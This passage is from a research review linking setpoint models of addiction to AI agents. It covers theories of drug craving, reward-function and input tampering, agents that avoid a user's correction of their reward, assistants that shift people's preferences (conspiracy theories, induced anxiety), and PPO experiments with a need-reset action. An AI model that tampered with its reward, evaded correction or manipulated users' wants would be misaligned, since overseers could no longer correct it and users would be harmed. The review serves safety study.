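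Their second criticism is stronger. A setpoint model has one setpoint for the whole animal, so it cannot easily explain why someone who feels no craving in hospital craves the drug on returning home. This is easier to explain if each environment has its own reference point, because months in hospital would not change the one for home.

The last criticism is about choices that don't involve the drug. In their example, a family meal scores 0.12 more than cleaning the house before addiction but only 0.09 more afterwards, so the person has less reason to choose carefully between them. A squared drive predicts that the difference will grow instead, if both activities reduce the same deficit as the drug. Suppose one activity raises the internal state from 0 to 1 and another raises it from 0 to 2. The second gives 17 more reward than the first when the setpoint is 10, and 37 more when it is 20.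 Asking people with and without an addiction to make such choices could distinguish between the two theories.

The reference-point theory does not easily explain the timing of craving. Rigoli and Pezzulo acknowledge that craving often grows during the first weeks of abstinence, whereas under their theory the reference point should fall from the start. The theory also implies that treatment should expose patients to the settings where they usually take the drug, without giving them the drug. Therapies of this kind help to some extent, but no more than other treatments.

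### Wanting more without needing or enjoying more

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's incentive-sensitisation theory, first published in 1993, separates wanting a drug from liking it. In their review, they describe rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the brain's main reward regions. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine makes an animal pursue a reward, but that the animal can enjoy the reward without it.

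On this theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to the drug and to anything they associate with it. Each encounter with such a cue makes them want the drug more, even if they enjoy it less. The change can last for years. It does not happen to everyone, and Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

They also describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users felt nothing from either and insisted that both were placebos, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often. This is good evidence that a drug can attract someone without producing noticeable pleasure. It is weaker evidence against a setpoint, because a small dose might reduce a deficit that the person cannot feel.

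The pattern of use is a better test. Most people take cocaine in short binges with pauses between them, and Robinson and Berridge report that rats on a similar schedule become more strongly motivated to seek it than rats with six or more hours of continuous access a day. In the setpoint model, pauses should make the problem milder because the setpoint recovers during time without cocaine. Sensitisation theory predicts that pauses make the problem worse, because it attributes the problem to repeated sharp rises in the drug's level.

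Researchers disagree more about whether sensitisation explains escalation under long access. Koob wrote in 2015 that little evidence supported the theory, and other critics noted that rats with long access lacked two usual signs of sensitisation, stronger movement and a larger release of dopamine in response to the drug. Robinson and Berridge reply that both signs appear if experimenters wait until 30 days after the last session, when tolerance and withdrawal have faded.

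In *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026) let genetically varied rats press a lever for cocaine, also gave them infusions they did not control, and tracked their movements with software. They concluded that growing attraction to the drug drove escalation, not tolerance or stronger movement. This finding supports the wanting half of the theory and counts against any account in which rats take more only because each dose has less effect. A higher setpoint is harder to rule out, because it also makes a dose more attractive without weakening its effect.

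### Habit or choice

Habit theory explains repeated drug seeking without assuming, as the theories so far all do, that the drug has become more valuable to the user in some way. With enough repetition, a cue such as the sight of a lever triggers drug seeking directly, without the animal expecting anything from the drug. In the stronger version, which researchers call compulsion, even bad experiences with the drug no longer weaken the response.

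To test for a habit, experimenters devalue a reward, for example by letting the animal have its fill, and then see whether the animal keeps working for it when no reward arrives. An animal that chooses by expected value will slow down at once. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) lists four animal studies in which devaluation reduced work for food but not for a drug. These studies are the best evidence for habit theory. But habits appear mostly when animals have a single lever, and they vanish as soon as the response delivers the devalued reward again. Drug users outside a laboratory, by contrast, have many options and usually get the drug.

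The evidence from people is weaker still. Hogarth found that eight of 11 such tests in human drug users gave no support to habit theory. In the other three, the drug users or the more dependent smokers also understood the task less well, including which response went with which cue. That could explain their results without any habit. Robinson and Berridge add that getting illegal drugs takes money, planning and improvisation, which a fixed response can't supply.

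Hogarth argues instead that people choose drugs deliberately because they expect the drugs to help, above all when they feel bad. In one experiment, smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted chose tobacco less often if the experimenters had put them in a good mood, and more often if their mood had worsened. A review of related work, *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability*, found that in 12 of 14 studies, people who use drugs to cope with bad feelings were more likely to choose the drug. Hogarth acknowledges, however, that many studies found more severely dependent drinkers were no more sensitive to mood than others, so mood may matter mainly for people who already use alcohol to cope.

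The dispute has since moved from whether habits exist to whether they become compulsive. Heinz and colleagues doubted that they do, partly because addicted patients differ from patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Ersche (2024) replied in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* that Heinz and colleagues had ignored what the two groups have in common. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) continued the argument in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*.

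A drug might also have a high value in one part of the brain and a low value in another. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) describes a model in which drug-induced dopamine gradually biases low-level habits, while the agent's more abstract estimate of the drug's value stays low. The agent keeps taking the drug despite this low estimate, as many addicted people describe themselves doing. The simulated rat in Keramati's 2017 setpoint model instead plans each dose.

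### Observations that separate the theories

Rats whose lever delivers cocaine space their doses evenly, which favours theories in which they regulate a level. In Ahmed and Koob's 2005 model, as Levy and colleagues describe it, the rat's next dose depends on the gap between the drug's current effect and a setpoint. That gap widens at a steady rate as the drug wears off. Redish's 2004 model does not adjust doses in this way, and incentive sensitisation explains how much an animal wants the drug but not when it will take the next dose. Even spacing also counts against pure habit, but it does not show that the setpoint moves, since a fixed setpoint would also produce even spacing.

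Relapse long after withdrawal favours other explanations over a shifting setpoint. Robinson and Berridge cite a study of cocaine users whose withdrawal was modest and fairly short, with no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. Yet many people relapse months or years after stopping, often when something reminds them of the drug. Incentive sensitisation predicts this most directly. Redish's model can also produce it, because the drug's learned value remains high if the person stays away from the places where the drug used to be available. If the setpoint recovers with abstinence, the person's need is no greater than it was before the first dose, so the setpoint alone cannot explain why former users are at special risk.

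Adaptation and learning can also work together, as in a simulated sea slug. Gribkova, Catanho and Gillette (2020), in *Simple Aesthetic Sense and Addiction Emerge in Neural Relations of Cost-Benefit Decision*, gave the slug a reward circuit that adapts to frequent reward, much like an opponent process, and a separate memory linking smells to rewards. Because the circuit had adapted to the drug, removing the drug caused withdrawal. After withdrawal had passed, they gave the slug an item that smelled like the drug but gave no reward. The slug quickly relapsed because its memory still linked the smell to reward, and it cut back only as that link weakened.

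Hogarth argues that drug-taking despite punishment reflects a high value for the drug more often than it reflects compulsion, because the animals that put up with shocks also work hardest for the drug when there are none. In the worked example of Redish's model, a penalty of 2 would deter an agent after six doses, when the drug's value is 1.13, but not after 100, when the value is 5.83. A higher setpoint or stronger wanting could also make an agent accept the penalty, so resistance to punishment counts against strict compulsion but doesn't distinguish among the other explanations.

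Varying the timing of the punishment could help distinguish the setpoint theory from Redish's model. Under the setpoint theory, a rat at its setpoint gains nothing from another infusion, so even a mild shock should stop it from pressing the lever soon after a dose. The shock should have less effect once the drug has worn off. In Redish's model, the learned value is equally high at both times, so the shock should have the same effect.

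The setpoint theory has its clearest advantage in explaining how drug intake changes with dose. Escalated rats take more at every dose, and the review *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure* notes that a simple change in sensitivity cannot explain this. If each milligram had lost half its effect, rats would stop working for a dose that had previously been just large enough. Incentive sensitisation and Redish's model can explain why rats would work harder at every dose, because in both the drug has become more attractive. But neither explains why a rat would press half as often when each infusion contains twice as much cocaine.

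## Whether an optimiser would move a setpoint on purpose

The simulated rat in the 2017 cocaine model raises its own setpoint without aiming to. An agent that foresaw this effect might take the drug partly to raise its setpoint, but the two agents' lever pressing would look the same to an observer.

Offering an agent a choice can show whether it moves its setpoint on purpose. Suppose a robot's battery is charged to 50 watt-hours and doesn't drain, its setpoint is 80, and the drive is the distance between them. One dock adds 10 watt-hours per visit, and another adds 10 and also raises the setpoint by 10. If the reward leaves out the shift, a first visit to either dock earns 10, so a robot with a discount factor of 0 has no reason to prefer one. A robot with γ = 0.9 would get a return of 27.1 from the first dock, where the gap closes after three visits, and 100 from the second, where it never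 closes. It chooses the second dock because that dock raises the setpoint. If only the second dock were available, both robots would keep returning to it forever, so their behaviour wouldn't reveal the difference.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause it and doing so increases the agent's observed reward. By this standard, the far-sighted robot has an instrumental goal to raise its setpoint, even if it doesn't represent the setpoint at all. A robot that learned by trial and error could come to prefer the second dock because visits there kept producing reward.

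### Changing the target or changing the reading

The robot's program computes the drive from the setpoint and a reading of the battery, so the robot has two ways to bring the drive to zero without charging. It can turn its setpoint down to 50 or make the battery gauge read 80. Everitt and colleagues call the first "reward function tampering" and the second "input tampering".

An agent tampers with its reward function when it influences that function by breaking a condition the designer relied on, such as that only the owner changes the setpoint. It tampers with the function's input when it changes, beyond what the designer intended, how the information the function receives relates to the facts that matter for the task.

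Both definitions depend on what the designer intended, so a shift in the setpoint is not tampering in itself. If the owner wants the robot to aim for 90 watt-hours before a long day's work, it is not tampering for the robot to raise its setpoint to 90 the night before. The same change before an idle day would be tampering. Someone who had only a list of the robot's states, actions and rewards could not tell the two cases apart.

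Tampering with the input can mislead the robot about its battery, whereas turning down the setpoint does not. If the robot uses the same gauge to calculate reward and to decide when to charge, a false reading may leave it stranded with a flat battery. Everitt and colleagues note that this risk discourages input tampering when the agent and its reward function share their observations, but not if the reward function has its own sensor.

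One remedy for input tampering is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of the raw reading. A robot that has rigged its gauge can still work out from its past actions that the battery holds about 50 watt-hours, so a reward based on that estimate would not rise. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. The remedy also does not protect the setpoint, because a robot that knows exactly how much charge it has can still lower its target to match.

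### Which way the setpoint would go

Suppose the robot can set its target to any value, with no penalty for the change itself, and can do so in the same step as charging. The table gives the return from four policies at γ = 0.9 under the three reward rules already described: the uncharged rule, which omits the effect of setpoint shifts; the charged rule, which includes it; and a penalty on the level of drive.

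| What the robot does | Uncharged | Charged | Level of drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −300 |
| Charges to 80 and stops | 27.1 | 27.1 | −29 |
| Lowers the setpoint to 50 and stops | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Charges forever, raising the setpoint by 10 each time | 100 | 0 | −300 |

Under the uncharged rule, the robot should keep its setpoint ahead of its charge, because lowering the setpoint would deprive it of relief it could have earned. It therefore never leaves the dock. Under the other two rules, it should lower the setpoint to its present charge and do nothing more, so it never visits the dock. Neither behaviour keeps the battery at the 80 watt-hours the owner wanted.

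A steeper drive makes the first problem worse. If the drive is the squared distance, a charge of 10 watt-hours earns a reward of 500 when the gap is 30 and 2,500 when it is 130. A robot under the uncharged rule would then have reason to raise its setpoint as far as it could before charging at all.

The case for lowering the setpoint is weaker in this example. Under the charged rule, the shift is worth 30 and charging is worth 27.1, and the shift is ahead only because it brings all the relief at once. If the shift took four steps to complete, it would be worth 21.9 and the robot would charge instead. Without discounting, an immediate shift and charging would both be worth 30, and any small penalty for driving to the dock would make the shift the better choice.

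A draining battery makes lowering the setpoint more attractive, because the robot would otherwise have to keep recharging indefinitely. A robot that lowered its setpoint in step with its charge would have a drive of zero until the battery was empty, and would get a perfect score under the level rule.

### Scoring a plan by the present setpoint

The robot gains from moving its setpoint because later setpoints help determine its later rewards. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a way to break that link. The agent uses a model of the world to simulate the states each plan would lead to, and scores them all with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

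Current-RF optimisation and the uncharged rule both ignore a shift during the step in which it happens, but the uncharged rule adopts the new setpoint for the next step of the same plan, while current-RF optimisation keeps one setpoint for the whole plan. If each press of the lever raises the internal state by 1 and then the setpoint by 1, and the agent starts 1 unit short, a plan of ten presses is worth 10 under the uncharged rule. Under current-RF optimisation, the same plan is worth −8 without discounting, because it takes the agent from 1 unit below its present setpoint to 9 units above it. The best plan under current-RF optimisation is to press once and stop.

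*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not change its utility function if it judges proposed changes to itself by its current utility function and makes only those that bring a strict gain. Such an agent won't change its discount factor either, so an impatient one has no reason to make itself patient.

However, pressing the lever moves the setpoint even when that is not the agent's goal. After one press the setpoint is 2, and the agent replans for this new target. How it then acts depends on whether its earlier plan took the change into account. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two variants on this basis. They use "TI" for time-inconsistency, the tendency of an agent with a changing reward function to undo or abandon its earlier plans.

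**A TI-ignoring agent** plans as if it would pursue its present setpoint forever. It presses the lever once, expecting to stop, but the press shifts the setpoint and leaves the agent 1 unit short, so it presses again. Each plan is worth 1 and none includes moving the setpoint, yet after ten steps the agent has pressed ten times. This design removes the motive for shifting the setpoint, but pressing still shifts it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes a corresponding risk for "ignorant" agents, which may damage themselves because they are indifferent to changes in themselves.

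**A TI-considering agent** expects its later self to pursue whatever setpoint that self has, but judges the outcome by its current setpoint. Suppose a second lever freezes the setpoint. With γ = 0.9, freezing first and then pressing is worth 0.90 by the current setpoint. Pressing first is worth only 0.19, because the agent foresees that its later self will freeze the setpoint at 2 and press once more. The agent therefore freezes the setpoint, presses once and stops, which is what a designer would want here.

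The same foresight is a problem when the setpoint needs correcting. If the robot's owner learns that a charge of 80 watt-hours wears out the battery and decides to lower the setpoint to 60, a TI-considering robot can predict that it will end up 20 watt-hours below its present target, so it has reason to keep away from the owner.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly pays for rocks and penalises diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent change the payments itself. They work out what an optimal agent of each type would do:

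| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes it to pay for both | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the two squares | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Accepts the user's correction | Diamonds |

They conclude that the choice between the two variants depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A setpoint that rises with use is the kind of accident that a TI-ignoring agent does nothing to prevent.

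Neither variant prepares well for a harmless change in the setpoint. If the setpoint is 0 and will soon rise to 2, the TI-ignoring agent waits for the rise, while the TI-considering agent has an incentive to stop it. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that scores its plans by the reward function it would have had under a fixed, harmless policy. If that policy is never to press the lever, the setpoint in the lever example would have stayed at 1, so the agent would press once and stop. The agent could still prepare for a rise that was going to happen anyway, because the setpoint would also have risen under the fixed policy.

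Under this third design, the agent may ignore a correction that its own conduct prompted. If the owner lowers the setpoint after noticing that the robot overheats while charging, the robot may calculate that a harmless robot, sitting still, would never have overheated and would have kept its old setpoint.

All of these guarantees require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Setpoints often break this condition. In a fever, for example, the body's temperature setpoint rises and the body shivers in response. Suppose the dock reads the robot's setpoint directly but, because of a fault, always stops charging 10 watt-hours short of it. A robot with a setpoint of 80 will then deliberately raise it to 90 to get 80 into the battery, even if it scores its plans by its present setpoint, a method meant to remove the motive for changing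 it. If it then adopts 90 as its target, it will raise the setpoint to 100.

### When the setpoint belongs to a person

People act on their setpoints, so those setpoints are almost never private in this sense. An AI system that serves someone can change what that person does by changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this situation with a model called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP).

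An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. A DR-MDP replaces the single reward function with one for each condition the person might be in. The person's condition, written θ, can change, and the system's actions can influence it. θ covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including beliefs and moods. Here it can stand for the person's setpoint.

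The difficulty is deciding which θ should judge each moment. One natural answer is the θ that the person has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time objective:

total = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

If R is drive reduction, this is the uncharged rule, because each step is scored against the setpoint the person held at the start of that step.

For example, a woman might have 1,000 dollars saved and want 3,000. An assistant helps her save 1,000 dollars a month, and it can also persuade her each month to want 1,000 more. It earns a point for every 1,000 dollars by which it closes the gap between her savings and her target, using her target at the start of the month. If it leaves her target alone, it earns 2 points in total. If it raises her target every month, she starts each month 2,000 dollars short, and it earns a point a month for as long as it keeps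 doing so.

Including the shift in the reward would remove this incentive, but the reward would then have to depend on the person's target both before and after the step. Carroll and colleagues observe that the most straightforward reading of the usual approach, which includes a changing preference in the state of the world, arbitrarily ignores the later preference. An assistant whose reward included the shift could also do just as well by persuading the woman that 1,000 dollars is enough. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which it is easier for an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied because the assistant has moved her target to where she already was.

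The real-time objective can favour influence even when the person objects to it at first. In another example, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 while he dislikes them, but it changes him so that he scores them at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to keep showing them. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified case where the person has two possible reward functions and can switch only once. If the average reward after the switch is higher than any policy could achieve without it, the real-time objective favours causing the switch over a long enough horizon.

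A shorter horizon does not reliably solve the problem. It gives the system less time to influence people and benefit from it, but it also makes the system ignore any harm that comes later. Misleading headlines bring clicks at once and lose the reader's trust later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose them. The first effect appears in the example of the two docks, where only the far-sighted robot seeks the shift. The second appears when pressing a lever brings a penalty ten steps later, and only the impatient agent presses it.

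A designer could also judge every step by θ₀, the person's condition at the start. With drive reduction, this initial-reward objective restores the cancellation between steps, so the total reward cannot exceed the starting drive. The savings assistant could earn at most 2 points, however long it worked and whatever it did to the woman's target.

The drawback is what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Suppose the woman has a child and now wants savings of 6,000 dollars. The assistant still loses a point for every thousand she saves beyond 3,000. If her target determines how much she saves, the assistant gains by persuading her to lower it back to 3,000. Relearning her preferences from time to time may not help, because by then she may sincerely say she wants 3,000.

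### Charlie's water target

An AI system may change someone's target even when it is judged by the original one, as an example in the appendix to the paper shows. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can either do nothing or make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three or four.

His reward has one part for missing his target and another for how much he worries. It starts at −1. If the system raises his target to 3, he drinks 2 units. This scores 0 by his original target of 2, but −5 by his new target, because he is still one unit short and is now anxious as well.

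Suppose the system serves Charlie for ten days and scores −1 on the first day whatever it does. The totals are then as follows.

| | Judged by his original target | Judged by his target each day |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving him alone | −10 | −10 |
| Raising his target to 3 | −1 | −46 |

The initial-reward objective therefore favours frightening Charlie, while the real-time objective favours leaving him alone. The system raises his target for the same reason the robot at the faulty dock raised its setpoint to 90. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is a little implausible, but people do something similar when they set their alarm clocks ten minutes fast because they know they will be late.

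The real-time objective does well here only because Charlie's reward depends on how far he is from his target. If he were instead rewarded for reducing that distance, the result would reverse. Leaving out the anxiety, the first scare takes Charlie from 1 unit to 2 while his target is still 2, which earns 1. The second takes him from 2 units to 3 while his target is 3, which earns another 1. He has then earned 2 from a starting drive of only 1, and he is still one unit short of his target. The total could grow without limit if his target could rise without limit. With the same drive-reduction reward, the initial-reward objective would stop after the first scare, because a second would take him past his original target and earn −1.

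Whether it is safe to judge each moment by the person's current target therefore depends on what the system gets credit for. If it gets credit for a low level of need, it has no reason to alarm Charlie, but if it gets credit for relieving need, it has a reason to alarm him again each time he catches up with his old target.

### The eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives across five small examples. The table shows what each objective recommends for Charlie with his original reward, which includes the anxiety.

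| Objective | How it judges what happens | What it recommends for Charlie |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By his target at each moment | Leave him alone |
| Final | By his target at the end | Leave him alone |
| Initial | By his target at the start | Raise his target to 3 |
| Natural shifts | By the targets he would have had without the system | Raise it to 3 |
| Constrained real-time | By his target at each moment, but his targets must develop as they would have without the system | Leave him alone |
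| Myopic | By his present target, one step ahead | Raising it to 4 counts as optimal |
| Privileged | By one target that the designer picks | Raise it to 3 if the designer picks 2, otherwise to 4 |
| ParetoUD | Every target he might have must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Raise it to 3 |

ParetoUD's recommendation is surprising because Carroll and colleagues designed the objective to allow only unambiguously good changes. (The name combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability".) Charlie's possible targets are 2, 3 and 4, and 2 units of water is better than 1 by any of them. ParetoUD compares outcomes under each target separately, so the comparison apparently never includes the worry that comes with moving from one target to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their model, which cannot directly express a preference about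 how one's own preferences change.

In three of the other four examples, ParetoUD recommends doing nothing, which is their main complaint about it. If a person's possible selves disagree enough, no action will satisfy all of them.

They conclude that each of the eight objectives either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful, and they suspect that no straightforward solution exists. A designer must either accept a system that helps only when nobody could object, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong.

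The best argument for this conclusion comes from two examples with identical states, actions, probabilities and rewards. In one, Bob's assistant turns him into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI trainer nudges Diana off the couch. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Most people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone, and many would want the trainer to nudge Diana, but no formula that takes only those inputs can give both answers. Similarly, if a coach and a drug dealer raise someone's setpoint by the same amount, we can't tell the two cases apart from the drive alone.

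Examples this small can prove that an objective sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues also chose the reward values themselves, and they assume that the system knows every reward function the person could have and how each action would change it. They argue that this assumption strengthens their case, because the dilemmas remain even with perfect knowledge.

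Real systems also face the problem of distinguishing a changed setpoint from ordinary satisfaction. Someone who has just had breakfast doesn't want another one, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change in the person's reward function. In drive-reduction terms, eating has changed the internal state but not the setpoint. However, a system that learns what people want from their choices may not distinguish this from a lowered setpoint, since either would reduce the person's interest in food.

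### Limits on how far a system may shift preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that rationality means satisfying them as far as possible. If they are right, closing the gap between a person's situation and their preferences is a poor measure of helping them, even when those preferences don't change.

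Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build directly on the DR-MDP but regard ParetoUD as too conservative, because it would often recommend inaction in real situations. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they propose to limit it. A system would maximise its estimate of a person's well-being subject to several constraints. One, called bounded influence, compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. It caps the total difference over time and adds a second limit intended to control how fast preferences may change.

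Applying the budget to a setpoint would stop endless escalation. If the baseline target stays fixed and the system raises the person's target by 1 every day, the daily differences between the two are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. These add up to 10 after four days, which uses up a budget of 10.

But the budget also runs out when the target moves only once. A single lasting rise of 1 adds 1 to the total every day, so it uses up the same budget in ten days, even if the person welcomes the change. For a service that someone uses for years, the designer would have to choose between a budget too small for any lasting change and one large enough to allow a lot of escalation early on.

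The formula for Kanwal and Tran's second limit restricts the target's difference from the baseline at each moment, although they describe it as a limit on speed. With a limit of 1, a target that rose by 1 a year would break the rule in the second year, just as one that rose by 1 a day would break it on the second day. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each day's difference with the previous day's.

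These flaws look repairable. Kanwal and Tran present the formulas as a sketch and leave open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the choice of baseline. The baseline is the hardest to settle. They acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing course is itself harmful, and give addiction as an example. If someone's drug use is already raising their setpoint, the no-intervention baseline includes that rise. A system that helped the person stop would move their setpoint away from the baseline and use up its budget, while a system that did nothing would use none.

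## What artificial agents did when they could relieve their own needs

Calculation can show which behaviour a reward favours, but a trained agent may never find that behaviour. When Metoyer gave agents an action that relieved all their simulated needs at once, nearly all of the agents failed to learn a task that would have doubled their return.

### Resetting three needs

Metoyer used two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid at a time. The reward for finishing on step t of a possible T is 1 − 0.9t/T, which is almost 1 for a quick solution and about 0.1 for a very slow one.

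The agent also earns drive-reduction reward for three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that has a setpoint of 0, starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, picking something up clears the need to grasp, and opening the door clears the need to open. The drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

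In both worlds, agents can choose from seven actions, one of which normally does nothing. For the test runs, Metoyer changed that action so that it set all three needs to zero. An agent that chooses it on the first step immediately receives a reward of 0.75.

This action resets the internal state, while the setpoints stay at 0 throughout. The needs grow at the same rate whether or not the agent uses the reset. These experiments show what can happen when relief is easy to get, but they do not test whether a moving setpoint causes repetition.

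The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. After an agent has acted for a while, PPO makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. It limits how much each update can change the policy, so that one unusual batch of experience does not undo earlier learning.

Each run lasted 2 million steps with γ at 0.99. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent was finishing at least 90% of its episodes by the end. Some runs also used advantage normalisation, a routine step that rescales the "better than expected" scores within each batch to a common spread.

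| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across all DoorKey runs, agents solved 2 of 80 with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. The KeyCorridor result was worse than the 6 of 20 that Metoyer had predicted.

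The agents that failed chose actions almost at random rather than spending all their time on the reset. Median entropy, a measure of randomness, was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings, and the maximum for seven actions is 1.95. The agents used the reset on 6 to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27% when needs grew faster, compared with 14% for an agent choosing purely at random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and their episodes usually ran almost to the time limit. Metoyer considers it safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

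### Why the reward favours finishing

With fixed setpoints, total relief cannot exceed the starting drive, which is 0.75 here. An agent that never finishes the task gets no task reward, so its total return cannot exceed 0.75 either. The DoorKey agents with the reset typically had returns of 0.69 to 0.72, close to this limit.

Finishing the task earns about twice as much. Metoyer found the shortest solution on 200 layouts of each grid, then added one reset at the start and sometimes another just before the goal. At the growth rates where agents had the reset, the best of these routes returned at least 1.46 on every layout. Solving a typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps and earns 0.98 from the task reward alone, before discounting.

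The best policy uses the reset but gains little from it. In a simplified version of DoorKey, the reset adds 0.012 to the best return when needs grow by 1/160 per step and 0.048 when they grow by 1/40.

Metoyer did the calculation for the 200 layouts after the experiments and assumed that the agent could see the whole grid. But agents without the reset solved the same tasks with the same limited view, so the view does not explain the failures. The agents with the reset could have earned as much by ignoring it.

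Without the reset, the relief signal helped agents in DoorKey with normalisation. Agents with only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding relief, with needs growing by 1/160 per step, raised this to 20. Adding the reset as well cut it to 1.

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent choosing at random uses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, so it probably already collects most of the available relief. It can then learn little from the relief signal except when to press. The reward for finishing is rare, and normalisation may let the frequent pulses of relief outweigh it. The runs without normalisation are inconclusive, because both the agents with the reset and those with only the task reward failed.

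The training logs are consistent with this account. In the DoorKey runs with the reset, the median agent first reached the goal after about 27,000 steps, very early in training. In 77 runs the agent reached the goal at least once but ended up failing. Only 7 of these agents had partly learned the task before their success declined. Most seem to have reached the goal by luck and learned nothing from it.

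Agents trained with PPO also get a small bonus for keeping their choices varied. If an agent's needs stay low whatever it does, this bonus might be enough to keep its choices nearly random. Metoyer did not vary the bonus, but cites experiments by Çağatan and Zhao in which language-model agents settled on a rewarding shortcut before they found safer behaviour. In those experiments, a small bonus did not prevent this, and a large one made training unstable.

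### Charging for the reset

Metoyer next subtracted a fixed cost each time the agent used the reset. These runs used DoorKey with normalisation and the slower growth rate.

| Cost per use | Runs solved | Share of steps spent on the reset | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

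In the simplified grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for using it exceeds 0.0114. The trained agents changed their behaviour at a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1. This range includes the threshold but is too wide to show that crossing it caused the change.

The penalty for resetting may instead have worked by reducing the reward for random behaviour. Without a penalty, agents reset about 39 times per episode. At 0.1 per reset, that many resets would subtract 3.9, about five times all the relief an agent can collect. At 0.01, they would subtract 0.39, leaving roughly half of the relief. Testing penalties between 0.01 and 0.1 would help distinguish the two explanations.

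With a penalty of 0.1 for using the reset, 7 of the 20 agents still used it at least once per episode, and the agents learned more slowly than those without the reset. Metoyer had expected this penalty to be too low and had predicted 3 solved runs.

### Repeated key pick-ups

The agents that kept dropping the key and picking it up again did not have the reset. In DoorKey with normalisation, more runs ended in this loop when needs grew faster. This happened in 0 of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/160 per step, 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

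Faster growth makes each repeated pick-up worth more, but that incentive may not explain why agents fell into the loop. A formula that Metoyer devised to measure how strongly the rewards favored the loop did not predict when agents would fall into it. The formula implied that lowering γ to 0.95 would leave at most 2 of 10 runs in the loop, but the actual number was 7, the same as before the change.

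The loop also depended on the task and the training method. No KeyCorridor run ended in the loop at any growth rate. At the fastest rate, the median agent peaked at 28 pick-ups per episode early in training, but nearly all the agents later gave this up. In DoorKey, turning normalisation off at a growth rate of 1/40 reduced looping runs from 9 of 20 to none.

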